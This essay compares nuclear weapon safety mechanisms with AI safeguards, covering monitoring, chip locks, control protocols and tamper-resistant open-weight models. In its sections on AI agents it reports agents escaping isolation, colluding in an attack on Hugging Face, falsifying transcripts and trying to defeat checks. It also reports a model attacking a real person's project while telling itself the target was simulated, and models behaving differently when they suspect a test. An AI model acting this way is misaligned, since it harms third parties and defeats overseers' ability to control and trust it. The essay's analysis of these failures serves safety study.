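In its report to the House Armed Services Committee, the panel proposed "red teams" to look for faults in every weapon. The teams would exclude the weapon's developers and could take unresolved disputes as high as the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. In any dispute, someone would have to show that the weapon was safe, not just that there was no evidence it was unsafe.

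### Retrofit and retirement

Sandia developed its system of strong and weak links in 1972. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Weapons* (2015) identifies the B61-5 bomb of 1977 as the first weapon to have it, and all later designs included it. Older weapons were upgraded later because building new ones had priority in the budget. In 1985 a presidential task group called it "distressing" that modifications had begun only in 1984, although engineers had identified the technical improvements in 1973. The panel noted in 1990 that the half of the stockpile still without the links did not meet the government's safety criteria, set 22 years earlier. Only a quarter of the stockpile had the less sensitive explosive.

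The end of the Cold War helped solve the problem, because the government could retire old weapons instead of rebuilding them. In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, in large part because of retirements. It described the weapons planned under the START II arms treaty as "fully protected" against accidental nuclear explosion. That claim was too strong, because nobody can demonstrate full protection, and the oldest weapons still lacked modern strong links in 1998.

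By 2012, concern had faded among specialists. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported that participants in a workshop that year, including weapon scientists, officials and independent experts, were "not greatly concerned" about the safety of existing warheads. According to Weaver, they worried more about cost, command and control, and new threats to security.

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's nuclear handbook, states that all American warheads meet the safety criteria. Modern requirements call for two independent strong links in each firing set. The chapter describes this arrangement as typical, so there may be exceptions, and it does not list which warheads have it. Some types lack the less sensitive explosive or a fire-resistant pit, a plutonium core with a barrier that contains the plutonium if it melts in a fire.

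The public evidence is clearest for weapons that the laboratories have recently rebuilt. Weaver describes the strong and weak links in this generation, which began with the W76-1 submarine warhead, as much more sophisticated than the first ones. The B61-12 bomb also has new links, although its managers set aside larger safety improvements because of cost and development time.

NNSA, the agency that builds the warheads, kept the B61-12 in production and scheduled three more types, the W80-4, W87-1 and W93, in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024). By October 2026 it had finished that year's components for the W80-4, according to the Department of Energy's *Learn more about Nuclear Stockpile*. It aims to complete the first W80-4 warhead by the end of September 2027. By the government's account, the stockpile of 2025 and 2026 therefore meets the criteria, but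 outsiders can't check this for each weapon.

### Perrow and Sagan on redundancy

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow challenged the strategy of adding safeguards. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and whose failures spread too fast for anyone to intervene. An extra safeguard may make matters worse, because it adds interactions that nobody foresaw and makes the system harder to understand.

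The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases is the B-52 that crashed near Thule while serving as a backup to the missile-warning station there. A nuclear explosion in the crash could have looked like a Soviet attack, so the backup had added a new way to cause the disaster it was meant to help prevent.

Sagan also argued that organisations have interests of their own. Officers may hide mistakes to protect their careers or their service's reputation, or blame a junior operator and leave the underlying fault uncorrected. Secrecy makes this easier. The slow withdrawal of the SRAM-A and the conflicts of interest that the Drell panel found both fit his account.

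Sandia takes some of these objections seriously. Brewer lists three ways in which people overestimate the value of redundancy, which Sagan also emphasised in later work:

- **Common-mode failure:** one event, such as bad training or a faulty test procedure, causes several safeguards to fail.
- **Social shirking:** people become less careful because they expect someone else to catch their errors.
- **Overcompensation:** people take more risk because they feel protected, as when a factory adds inspectors and then speeds up production.

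Suppose each of two careful inspectors misses one defect in a hundred. If they work independently, together they miss one in 10,000. But if each relies on the other and becomes less careful, so that the first misses one in ten and the second misses half of those, one defect in twenty gets through, five times as many as one careful inspector would miss alone.

Perrow's critics at Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous and complex work with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of deferring to whoever has the relevant expertise. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had set out to explain how such organisations perform so well, and had never claimed that accidents were impossible.

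Their examples are only partly comparable to weapon safety. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and soon finds out when a procedure is bad, whereas weapon engineers may work for decades without seeing their safeguards face a real accident. They can also lose what earlier engineers knew. Weaver reports that much of that experience disappeared after new weapon design stopped in the early 1990s, and the engineers who later worked on the W76-1 had to reconstruct the reasons for old design choices.

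Perrow and Sagan's objections apply less to the hardware than to the people who design, build, inspect and handle the weapons. A weak link does not become less reliable because a strong link is there, and designers keep the number of safeguards small to limit unexpected interactions. People can still introduce the same mistake into both strong links, so passive hardware reduces the problem but does not remove it.

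### What a clean record can prove

None of the 32 accidents on the official list caused a nuclear detonation. If each had been a fair test of the same safeguards, the 95% upper bound on the risk would be about 9% per accident, some 90,000 times the Walske limit. The true bound is higher, because many of the early weapons had no capsule inside. The record also includes no test of the modern system, because the only listed accident after 1977, at Damascus, involved a warhead of an older design.

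The limit for normal environments, one in a billion per warhead lifetime, is even harder to demonstrate. If 100,000 warheads had each completed a full service life without a premature detonation, that record would support a claim of only about one in 33,000 per lifetime.

A clean record can rule out high risks. The early Defense Department study was wrong to predict that an accidental atomic explosion was certain in any decade of carrying the bombs on aircraft. But its estimate of a one-in-five chance for hydrogen bombs could have been right, since that would leave an 80% chance of a decade without an explosion.

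The safety record is partly the result of fewer accidents. The Drell panel noted that no accident had dispersed plutonium since the United States stopped flying armed bombers on alert in 1968. Ending those flights made the public safer, but the record since then is little evidence of how a weapon would respond to a crash, which is what the one-in-a-million limit covers.

Weaver quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Feynman compared trusting past successes to playing Russian roulette, where surviving one shot is little comfort for the next. Repeated survival is still some evidence about the gun. If someone pulled the trigger 32 times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, a six-shooter with one bullet would have only a 0.3% chance of never firing, so 32 clicks would be good reason to think that this was some other gun.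 But a gun that fired once in a thousand pulls would have a 97% chance of never firing, and one that fired once in a million would almost certainly not fire, so 32 clicks could not show which of those two guns it was.

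## What changes when the threat can study the safeguard?

The one-in-a-million standard covers accidents such as fires, but some threats, unlike a fire, look for the weakest part of a weapon. A threat models a safeguard when it represents how the safeguard works and chooses its actions accordingly. Even a very rare weakness may be enough for a threat that can do this to defeat the safeguard.

Weapon designers guard against accidents and against people, such as thieves or disloyal officers, who search for weaknesses in the safeguards. With AI, the safeguarded system itself might also search for them. A warhead can't do this because it has no goals and no model of its surroundings, but an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) may have both.

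In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that such an agent could learn about the institute from inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that an agent can acquire such knowledge, not that it would use it against a safeguard.

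### Chance and search

Suppose a safeguard may face a million different conditions, all equally likely in an accident, and exactly one of them defeats it. A random accident has a one in a million chance of defeating it. Against the same safeguard, a searcher who can check *k* different conditions has a *k* in a million chance, and one who can check them all is certain to succeed.

The probability that an accident produces a particular condition does not depend on whether that condition defeats the safeguard, but an adversary who can study the safeguard chooses conditions because they might defeat it. A failure rate is an average over the conditions that accidents produce, so it does not apply to an adversary, whose chances of success depend on whether the safeguard has a weakness and how hard that weakness is to find.

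Finding a weakness among a million possible conditions may not be very hard. At one try per second, checking them all takes less than twelve days, and 1,200 searchers who divided the work would need about 14 minutes. If each failed try also revealed which half of the remaining conditions contained the weakness, 20 tries would be enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. This is why coded locks limit the number of tries.

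Random testing is unlikely to reveal such a weakness. If engineers tried 3,000 conditions at random, the safeguard would have a 99.7% chance of passing every time.

Adding a second safeguard also helps less against a searcher than against an accident. Suppose that each of two safeguards has a thousand possible conditions, one of which defeats it. If they fail independently, an accident defeats both one time in a million. A searcher who can work on them separately needs at most 2,000 tries, 1,000 for each. The search grows to a million tries only if the searcher can't tell that one safeguard has been defeated until both have.

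Multiplying two safeguards' failure rates also gives the wrong probability that both will fail. Suppose that one AI system in a thousand tries to defeat its safeguards, with a 90% chance of getting past each one, and the other systems never try. Each safeguard then fails in 9 systems out of 10,000, and multiplying the two rates gives a joint risk of about 0.8 in a million. The true risk is 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 810 in a million, which is a thousand times the calculated one. This is true even if the safeguards have no parts in common, because the system trying to defeat them is a common cause of failure. Once the first safeguard has failed, a capable system is probably trying to defeat both, so the second is likely to fail too.

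### Six principles and three threats

Most weapon surety principles were responses to accidents. The table lists the assumption behind each principle and whether it holds for each threat.

| Principle | What it assumes | Accident | Person | The system itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Nothing looks for a gap in the barrier | Holds while the barrier lasts | Fails given enough time and tools | Doubtful, because useful work requires openings |
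| Incompatibility | Nothing is trying to produce the right signal | Holds for a well-chosen signal | Fails once the person knows the signal and can send it | Fails if the system can learn and send the signal, or persuade someone to send it |
| Inoperability | The danger itself breaks an essential part | Holds if the fire reaches the weak link in time | Fails, because a thief can avoid heating the weapon | Fails if the system can avoid the trigger or another copy can carry on |
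| Independence | No shared cause defeats several safeguards | Holds if designers have removed shared causes | Fails, because the attacker is a shared cause | Fails for the same reason, and copies can share what they learn |
| Environmental sensing | Only real use produces the right conditions | Mostly holds, but not in an unintended launch | Weaker, because a person can plan to imitate the conditions | Reversed in tests, where the system judges whether conditions are real |
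| Tamper response | Tampering leaves a sign, and each failed attempt is costly | Not its purpose | Holds best, because designers had people in mind | Holds only if the system can't hide the signs or spread the cost over many copies |

An AI agent is harder to isolate than a warhead, which can spend decades behind a closed barrier, because the agent usually has to exchange information with other software to do its work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another group, Redwood Research, joined its staff for the investigation.

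About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and were trying to get a passing score anyway. The incident shows that agents will look for a gap in their isolation when one would help them with a task. It is weak evidence against isolation in general, because the shared service they used to communicate did not appear to be designed to keep its users apart.

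Incompatibility depends even more on the absence of an adversary searching for a way past it. Spray and Cooper limit their safety goal for the unique signal to accidents "in the absence of human action", so the pattern need not be secret. Burning cables are unlikely to produce 24 events in the right order, but a language model can write any sequence that a person can. To keep a model from sending the signal, designers have to rely on security measures, either keeping the signal secret or denying the model access to the channel.

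A fire cannot adapt to avoid triggering a weak link, but a system that knows which behaviour will cause its operators to disable it can avoid that behaviour and look for another way to get the same result. Disabling software is also less effective because other copies of the program keep running, whereas a warhead with a melted capacitor stays inoperable.

Tamper response is the only one of the six that designers developed with an intelligent opponent in mind, but it works only if each failed attempt sets the attacker back. If a lock shuts permanently after ten tries, a thief with one weapon gets only those ten. If 1,200 copies of an AI system each faced such a lock with the same four-digit code and shared their results, they would have 12,000 tries between them, more than enough to test all 10,000 codes. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information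 for the group, so a penalty on the individual agent did not always deter them.

A tamper response also depends on reliably detecting tampering. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Every case it found was small, but it could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect.

Unlike a fire, an opponent that models safeguards can be deterred by one that doesn't exist. The agents already had a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they didn't use it because they expected an automated check on how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents' belief in it stopped the simple form of cheating, but it also led them to look for ways to defeat the check, and the attack on Hugging Face came out of that search.

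### When the system checks whether the test is real

A warhead's environmental sensing device checks whether a flight is real. An AI system may likewise check whether its situation is real or a test, so its testers, like a thief who has to imitate a missile launch, must imitate real conditions. If the imitation is poor, the test shows only how the system behaves when it suspects that nothing is at stake or that someone is judging its conduct.

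A test can overstate the danger if the model believes its surroundings are simulated, because it may then do things it would not do to real people. If the model instead suspects that its conduct is being tested, it may behave unusually well, and the test will understate the danger.

A model that mistakes reality for a test can do direct harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project while describing the project's maintainer as part of the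 exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had simply made a mistake. The researchers returned the model to the point just before the attack, in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 clarifications to its summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it direct questions.

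Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run even with all 16 clarifications, although after only about four it usually answered, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack was much more effective, but it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

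The researchers also identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One circular argument was that the exercise must have a solution and the other routes were blocked, so this route must be part of it. Another was that dates in 2026 were a sign of an artificial world, although the model came out in June 2026.

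Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and suggest that training may have favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task. They had no access to the details of the training, so their evidence for the cause is indirect. There is stronger evidence that the errors were one-sided. The reading from a weapon's accelerometer does not depend on whether a launch would be convenient, but Mythos 5 was judging whether its surroundings were real while trying to complete a task that was easier if they were not.

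The error is also less safe than a sensor's usual failure, because a warhead that does not detect a real flight stays unarmed, whereas Mythos 5 went ahead when it concluded that its target was not real. Testers can cause the same mistake. In four separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

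### The security mindset

People who design against opponents tend to notice how ordinary things could be misused. In *The Security Mindset*, the computer-security specialist Schneier (2008) recalls a toy ant farm that came with a card to send to the manufacturer, which would then mail the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to anyone he named.

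Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this way of thinking to AI safety. In MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), he argues that imagining attacks and blocking each one is only "ordinary paranoia". Someone with a security mindset looks for a design that depends on few assumptions, so it also resists attacks nobody has thought of. For example, an ordinary paranoid might add extra protections around a website's password file. A better design stores the passwords only in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse, so a thief gains much less by stealing the file.

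Sandia's safety themes have the same aim, but their authors could still assume that a fire would not choose which parts to burn.

The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, is about systems so new that their builders have to invent their own best practices. These systems may also face "adverse optimization pressures". The builders of a simple website can look up the usual defences and use software others have checked, but Yudkowsky thinks the builders of advanced AI can't do the equivalent. If an AI system searches widely for ways to reach a goal, and getting past a safeguard would help, it may find that option even if it isn't hostile to the safeguard. The OpenAI agents behaved much like this when they were pursuing a passing score and the scoring system was an obstacle.

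The argument depends on the claim that AI systems will search in ways that conflict with their safeguards, which an analogy with computer security cannot establish. The 2026 incidents support that claim for some systems under pressure to complete hard or impossible tasks in cybersecurity exercises, but they are weaker evidence of how AI systems behave in everyday work.

A company can also succeed without anticipating every opponent. PayPal's founders did not at first expect fraud to be a serious problem, yet the company prospered partly because it became good at fighting fraud. Companies can learn this way if they survive the early losses. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for systems whose first serious failure could be unrecoverable.

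### Are nuclear weapons the easier case?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make that argument in *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They give ten reasons why nuclear weapons are easier to manage than superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humanity. Several concern politics and business. For example, world leaders already treat nuclear war as unacceptable, and private companies are not enlarging nuclear stockpiles tenfold every year. Others bear directly on surety. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than people, do not improve themselves and "don't make their own plans", and scientists understand them fairly well.

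The point about plans matters most here because it separates a safeguarded AI system from a warhead. The point about scientific understanding is only partly right. Physicists can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it, as the supplement says. But Sandia's tests on burnt circuit boards and later three-dimensional calculations showed that weapon engineers had misunderstood how their weapons behaved in accidents.

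Yudkowsky and Soares add that humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence, whereas the rest of the world can learn from an explosion at a nuclear power plant. Whether they are right depends on how much we can learn about stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones. UK AISI did learn from the July 2026 incidents and, Anthropic notes, no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. But a precaution that contains today's models may not contain a system much better at finding gaps.

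Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also conclude that the differences between the two technologies matter more than the similarities, but mainly because AI is harder to govern. Dozens of private firms develop it, no clear line separates peaceful from harmful systems, and users can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by training it further. They quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wanted to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that rivals would want each other to use.

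The history behind this proposal is less encouraging than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They write that the Americans shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union, but the Soviets turned down the 1971 offer. These locks also restrain people, so an AI version might control who can use a system, but it would not control what the system does after an authorised person switches it on.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) put more weight on the continuity with ordinary engineering. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of established safety practice. The largest of their eight categories of risk was noise and unusual data, which resembles the problem of accidents. Another was deliberate attack, and the smallest was undesirable behaviour, which included research on whether an AI system would accept correction and what happens when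 it can change its own code.

The review therefore makes a good case for borrowing from engineers who deal with accidents and human attackers. It is less informative about systems that work against their own safeguards, because few of the papers it covers deal with them. Its literature search took place in November 2023 and concentrated on peer-reviewed work, so it also missed much of the research on this problem.

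### What builders can do that lock designers cannot

An AI system may be easier to deal with than a human opponent because its builders can, at least roughly, train it to be honest, make a thousand copies of it to experiment on, and read its thoughts, none of which weapon designers can do with a thief.

AI developers can shape a system's motives through training, and some researchers want to design systems that have no reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that, in principle, people who knew exactly what they were doing could make many choices about how an AI thinks, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But they deny that anyone is close to that level of understanding.

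In a second experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, which used 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The experiment therefore cannot show whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which it was, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

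A low rate can have other causes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the limits of its task. A more capable model with the same motives might overcome them. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32% of runs, but that figure is hard to interpret because 89% of runs included a statement by the model that its tool results were fabricated.

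Software is much easier to test repeatedly than a weapon part, because it can be copied and testing doesn't destroy it the way a test fire destroys the part. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident 225 times for each of ten models, and Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts to search for incidents like its own four.

Repetition is less useful if the system can recognise a test. Suppose that it recognises a fraction *q* of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Then *n* tests provide only *n*(1 − *q*) observations of how it behaves when it does not suspect one. If none of them shows a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that state is about

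3 / [*n*(1 − *q*)]

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests if the system recognises none of them, and 30 million if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises every test, no number is enough. Testers also don't know what share of tests the system recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

More realistic tests can reduce *q*. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could distinguish tests from real use when prompted, but could not reliably tell the institute's most realistic set-up from real deployment data. The study confirmed no cases of sabotage. Later in April 2026, UK AISI reported that when it started models partway through sabotage, Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. It warned that models' growing awareness of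 being tested limits what such results can show.

Realistic tests can still miss sabotage. In November 2025, UK AISI pointed out that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this. Millions of ordinary trials may never include the rare opportunity in which such a model would act, so testers have to search for it, much as Sandia's engineers attacked their colleagues' locks.

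Inspecting a model can reveal more than observing its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and both 2026 investigations relied heavily on these records. The records showed that the OpenAI agents had identified the attack as outside their task, which their actions alone would not have revealed.

Written reasoning is still incomplete evidence. Of the runs in which a model continued the replayed attack, 11% to 57%, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Bad reasoning can also mislead a monitor. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the model's argument made its actions look acceptable.

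So far, agents seem to hide their reasoning less carefully than their actions. The OpenAI agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. METR was not sure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so they may not have learned to treat it as affecting their score.

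## Which of these mechanisms have been copied for AI, and do they hold?

Most AI safeguards that resemble nuclear surety are meant to stop people from misusing AI. Like the engineers who built coded locks, their designers face an intelligent opponent who may have plenty of time and tools. Some have tried to protect the chips that train and run AI models. Others work on the finished model or the data it learns from.

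### Votes on a training run

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to count and guard than software. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses dividing control of the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, or giving it to a third party. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes on the use of large amounts of computing power. The paper cites permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent. It calls the proposal speculative and suggests only extreme scenarios might justify it.

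A permissive action link (PAL) is only a loose precedent, because it opens for anyone who has the right code and does not count votes. A Minuteman missile squadron is a closer match, since a launch there takes votes from two of five crews.

Vetoes would make it harder to get approval for harmless work. Suppose five parties decide independently, and each approves a harmless training run 95% of the time. If every party has a veto, only 77% of harmless runs go ahead. If any three votes are enough, 99.9% go ahead, but three parties acting together could also approve a dangerous run. Sastry and colleagues also object on political grounds that everyone with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress.

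The voters would also need to know what they were voting on, but a developer may want to keep the details of a training run secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help, because these cryptographic methods can prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### A sealed chip and an expiring licence

Cloud companies already use software to enforce rules in their own data centres. But someone who owns the chips can replace the software, so a lock meant to restrict the owner has to be in the hardware.

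*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes such a lock. The manufacturer would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about how the owner had used the chip. A government could then check, for example, without seeing a rival's model, that the rival had trained it with less than an agreed amount of computation.

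The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as allowing computations above a certain size only while the chip holds an unexpired operating licence. It could also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner or a group of states might have the power to change the rules.

An expiring licence fails safe if the harm to be prevented is unlicensed computing. A smuggled chip would no longer be able to run large jobs once its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. But a breakdown at the licensing office would also stop lawful work. If licences lasted 90 days and owners renewed them only on the last day, a week's outage would stop about 8% of the chips. Owners could renew earlier, but then a stolen chip would usually have more time left on its licence. PAL designers faced the same conflict,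 but a country hardly ever needs to unlock a warhead for actual use, whereas a data centre runs all day.

All of this depends on keeping the owner out of the enclosure, and Petrie and colleagues want it to resist even a determined state. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase the secrets on both chips, including the private key that the guarantee processor uses to sign its statements. Other parties would then have no reason to believe anything the processor reported. Optionally, the device could also blow many microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. The design would keep the tamper sensors separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger them remotely.

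Protecting an AI chip from tampering is harder than protecting a warhead. Warheads are guarded and few outsiders get hold of one, but the owner of an AI chip has it legally and can buy more to practise on. A thief who ruins a stolen warhead has nothing left, whereas a company that buys 1,000 chips and ruins 100 while learning to open the enclosure still has 900, and may be able to use the same method on all of them. The tamper response destroys a chip at each failed attempt, but that loss is small compared with what the attacker can gain.

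Distrust between countries made nuclear locks hard to share. The proposal by Petrie and colleagues deals with that distrust better, because they want the whole design to be open source so that every government can inspect it. Attackers could read the design too, so its security would have to come from the keys and the enclosure.

A chip lock also has to detect which computations to block, whereas a nuclear lock stops the weapon from working at all until someone enters the code. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching for weaknesses in software. The computation may be the same whether the user intends to repair the weaknesses or exploit them, in which case the guarantee processor can't distinguish the two uses. It is easier for a lock to limit how much computation someone does than to limit what they do with the results.

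Petrie and colleagues think the locks could govern only the most computationally demanding AI work. They expect some people to assemble smaller collections of unlocked chips, and any country that makes its own chips could leave an agreement by producing unlocked ones.

In 2025 they were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected that very secure enclosures and sophisticated checks might take several years to develop. The first versions of the full design might have to rely on ordinary locks, seals and security cameras. The nearest existing technology was confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts the data it is working on and can prove how its owner has configured it. On AI chips, it did not yet cover jobs spread over several processors.

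### Tracking chips in 2026

The rules closest to adoption in the United States are much more modest and concern where chips are located. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA, a leading AI chip maker, announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence software. Customers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors.

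Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to prevent the smuggling of advanced chips to China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act is one of the three, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes this as his first sign of support for the measures. They were not yet law in early December.

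The act does not necessarily require a lock, or even a change to the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic inspections of the customer's site would count. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, so a customer might move chips before the inspectors came. This is a fair criticism of the wording, although the department could make its inspections unannounced.

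In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when journalists asked about it. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that some tracking is feasible, but it has been used by customers who cooperate with the tracking, which smugglers will not do.

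The strictest option in the act is a ping, in which the chip sends a signal that helps establish its location. Such a check can rely on a physical limit, much as a weak link relies on a melting point. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a query within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. The owner can only delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away. The check still fails if another device can answer in the chip's place, so the chip again needs tamper resistance, this time to keep its private key secret.

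Even a perfect location check doesn't do the job of a permissive action link (PAL), because a smuggled chip keeps working after its owner fails the check. Location checks are closer to the arrangement of the 1940s, when the United States had no locks on its bombs and relied on knowing who held them. Tracking can still deter smuggling if the authorities punish the companies involved. But it can't disable a chip held by someone the authorities can't punish, whereas an expiring licence could.

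### Models that should break when someone tampers with them

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can then download the model and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers have looked for something like a nuclear weapon's tamper response, so that harmful retraining would either fail or ruin the model.

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposes a training method that simulates attempts to adapt a model to a forbidden task and adjusts the weights so that these attempts work poorly. In a test on a small language model meant to identify people's professions but not their gender, the method largely prevented the model from learning to identify gender and did not harm its performance on professions.

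*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) applied a similar idea to much larger models. Its method, TAR, has two nested loops. The inner loop simulates several steps of harmful training, and the outer loop changes the model so that this training is less effective. TAR needs a new simulated attack for each defensive update, so simulating long attacks soon takes too much compute to be practical, while a real attacker can keep training for as long as they like.

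PATCHER, a method from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), reduces this cost by reusing each attack. It first simulates a long attack and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then makes many defensive updates that reduce the quantity

*L* = α *L*safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) *L*safe(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and *L*safe measures how far the model is from giving safe answers. The first term is the error after the simulated attack, the second is the error without it, and α sets the balance between them. The resulting model should give safe answers both as released and after someone has pushed its weights in the harmful direction.

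The researchers ran their main tests on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. They retrained it on harmful examples and measured the attack success rate, roughly how often it then complied with harmful requests. On three sets of test questions, the rate was 56%, 39% and 59% with ordinary fine-tuning, the next-best method, and 18%, 18% and 27% with PATCHER. The paper's headline claim of reductions between 53% and 68% comes from these three results.

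However, they all use the same collection of harmful training examples. With another collection, the attack success rate on the first set of questions was 71%, hardly better than the 76% for ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker can choose the collection, so the 71% is more relevant than the 18%. TAR had higher attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning in all nine comparisons, between 72% and 97%, although these figures come from the developers of a competing method.

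Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested a wider range of models a few months before PATCHER appeared. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 settings for each kind. They scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. For every model, including five with extra defences such as TAR, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

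Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. This makes their benchmark a good test of whether a model self-destructs when tampered with, because an attack that broke the model would not count. When they dropped the condition, some models looked more harmful but had lost so much ability that they might have been of little use in practice. Some attacks wrecked the model, but in every case the attacker could find one that left it working.

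A review by Stephen Casper and colleagues examined how well defences against harmful training survive outside testing. Developers often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of such training. When other researchers attacked the models, the most resistant one withstood several hundred. Designers tend to test for attacks they have already thought of, which is why Sandia had its engineers attack one another's locks.

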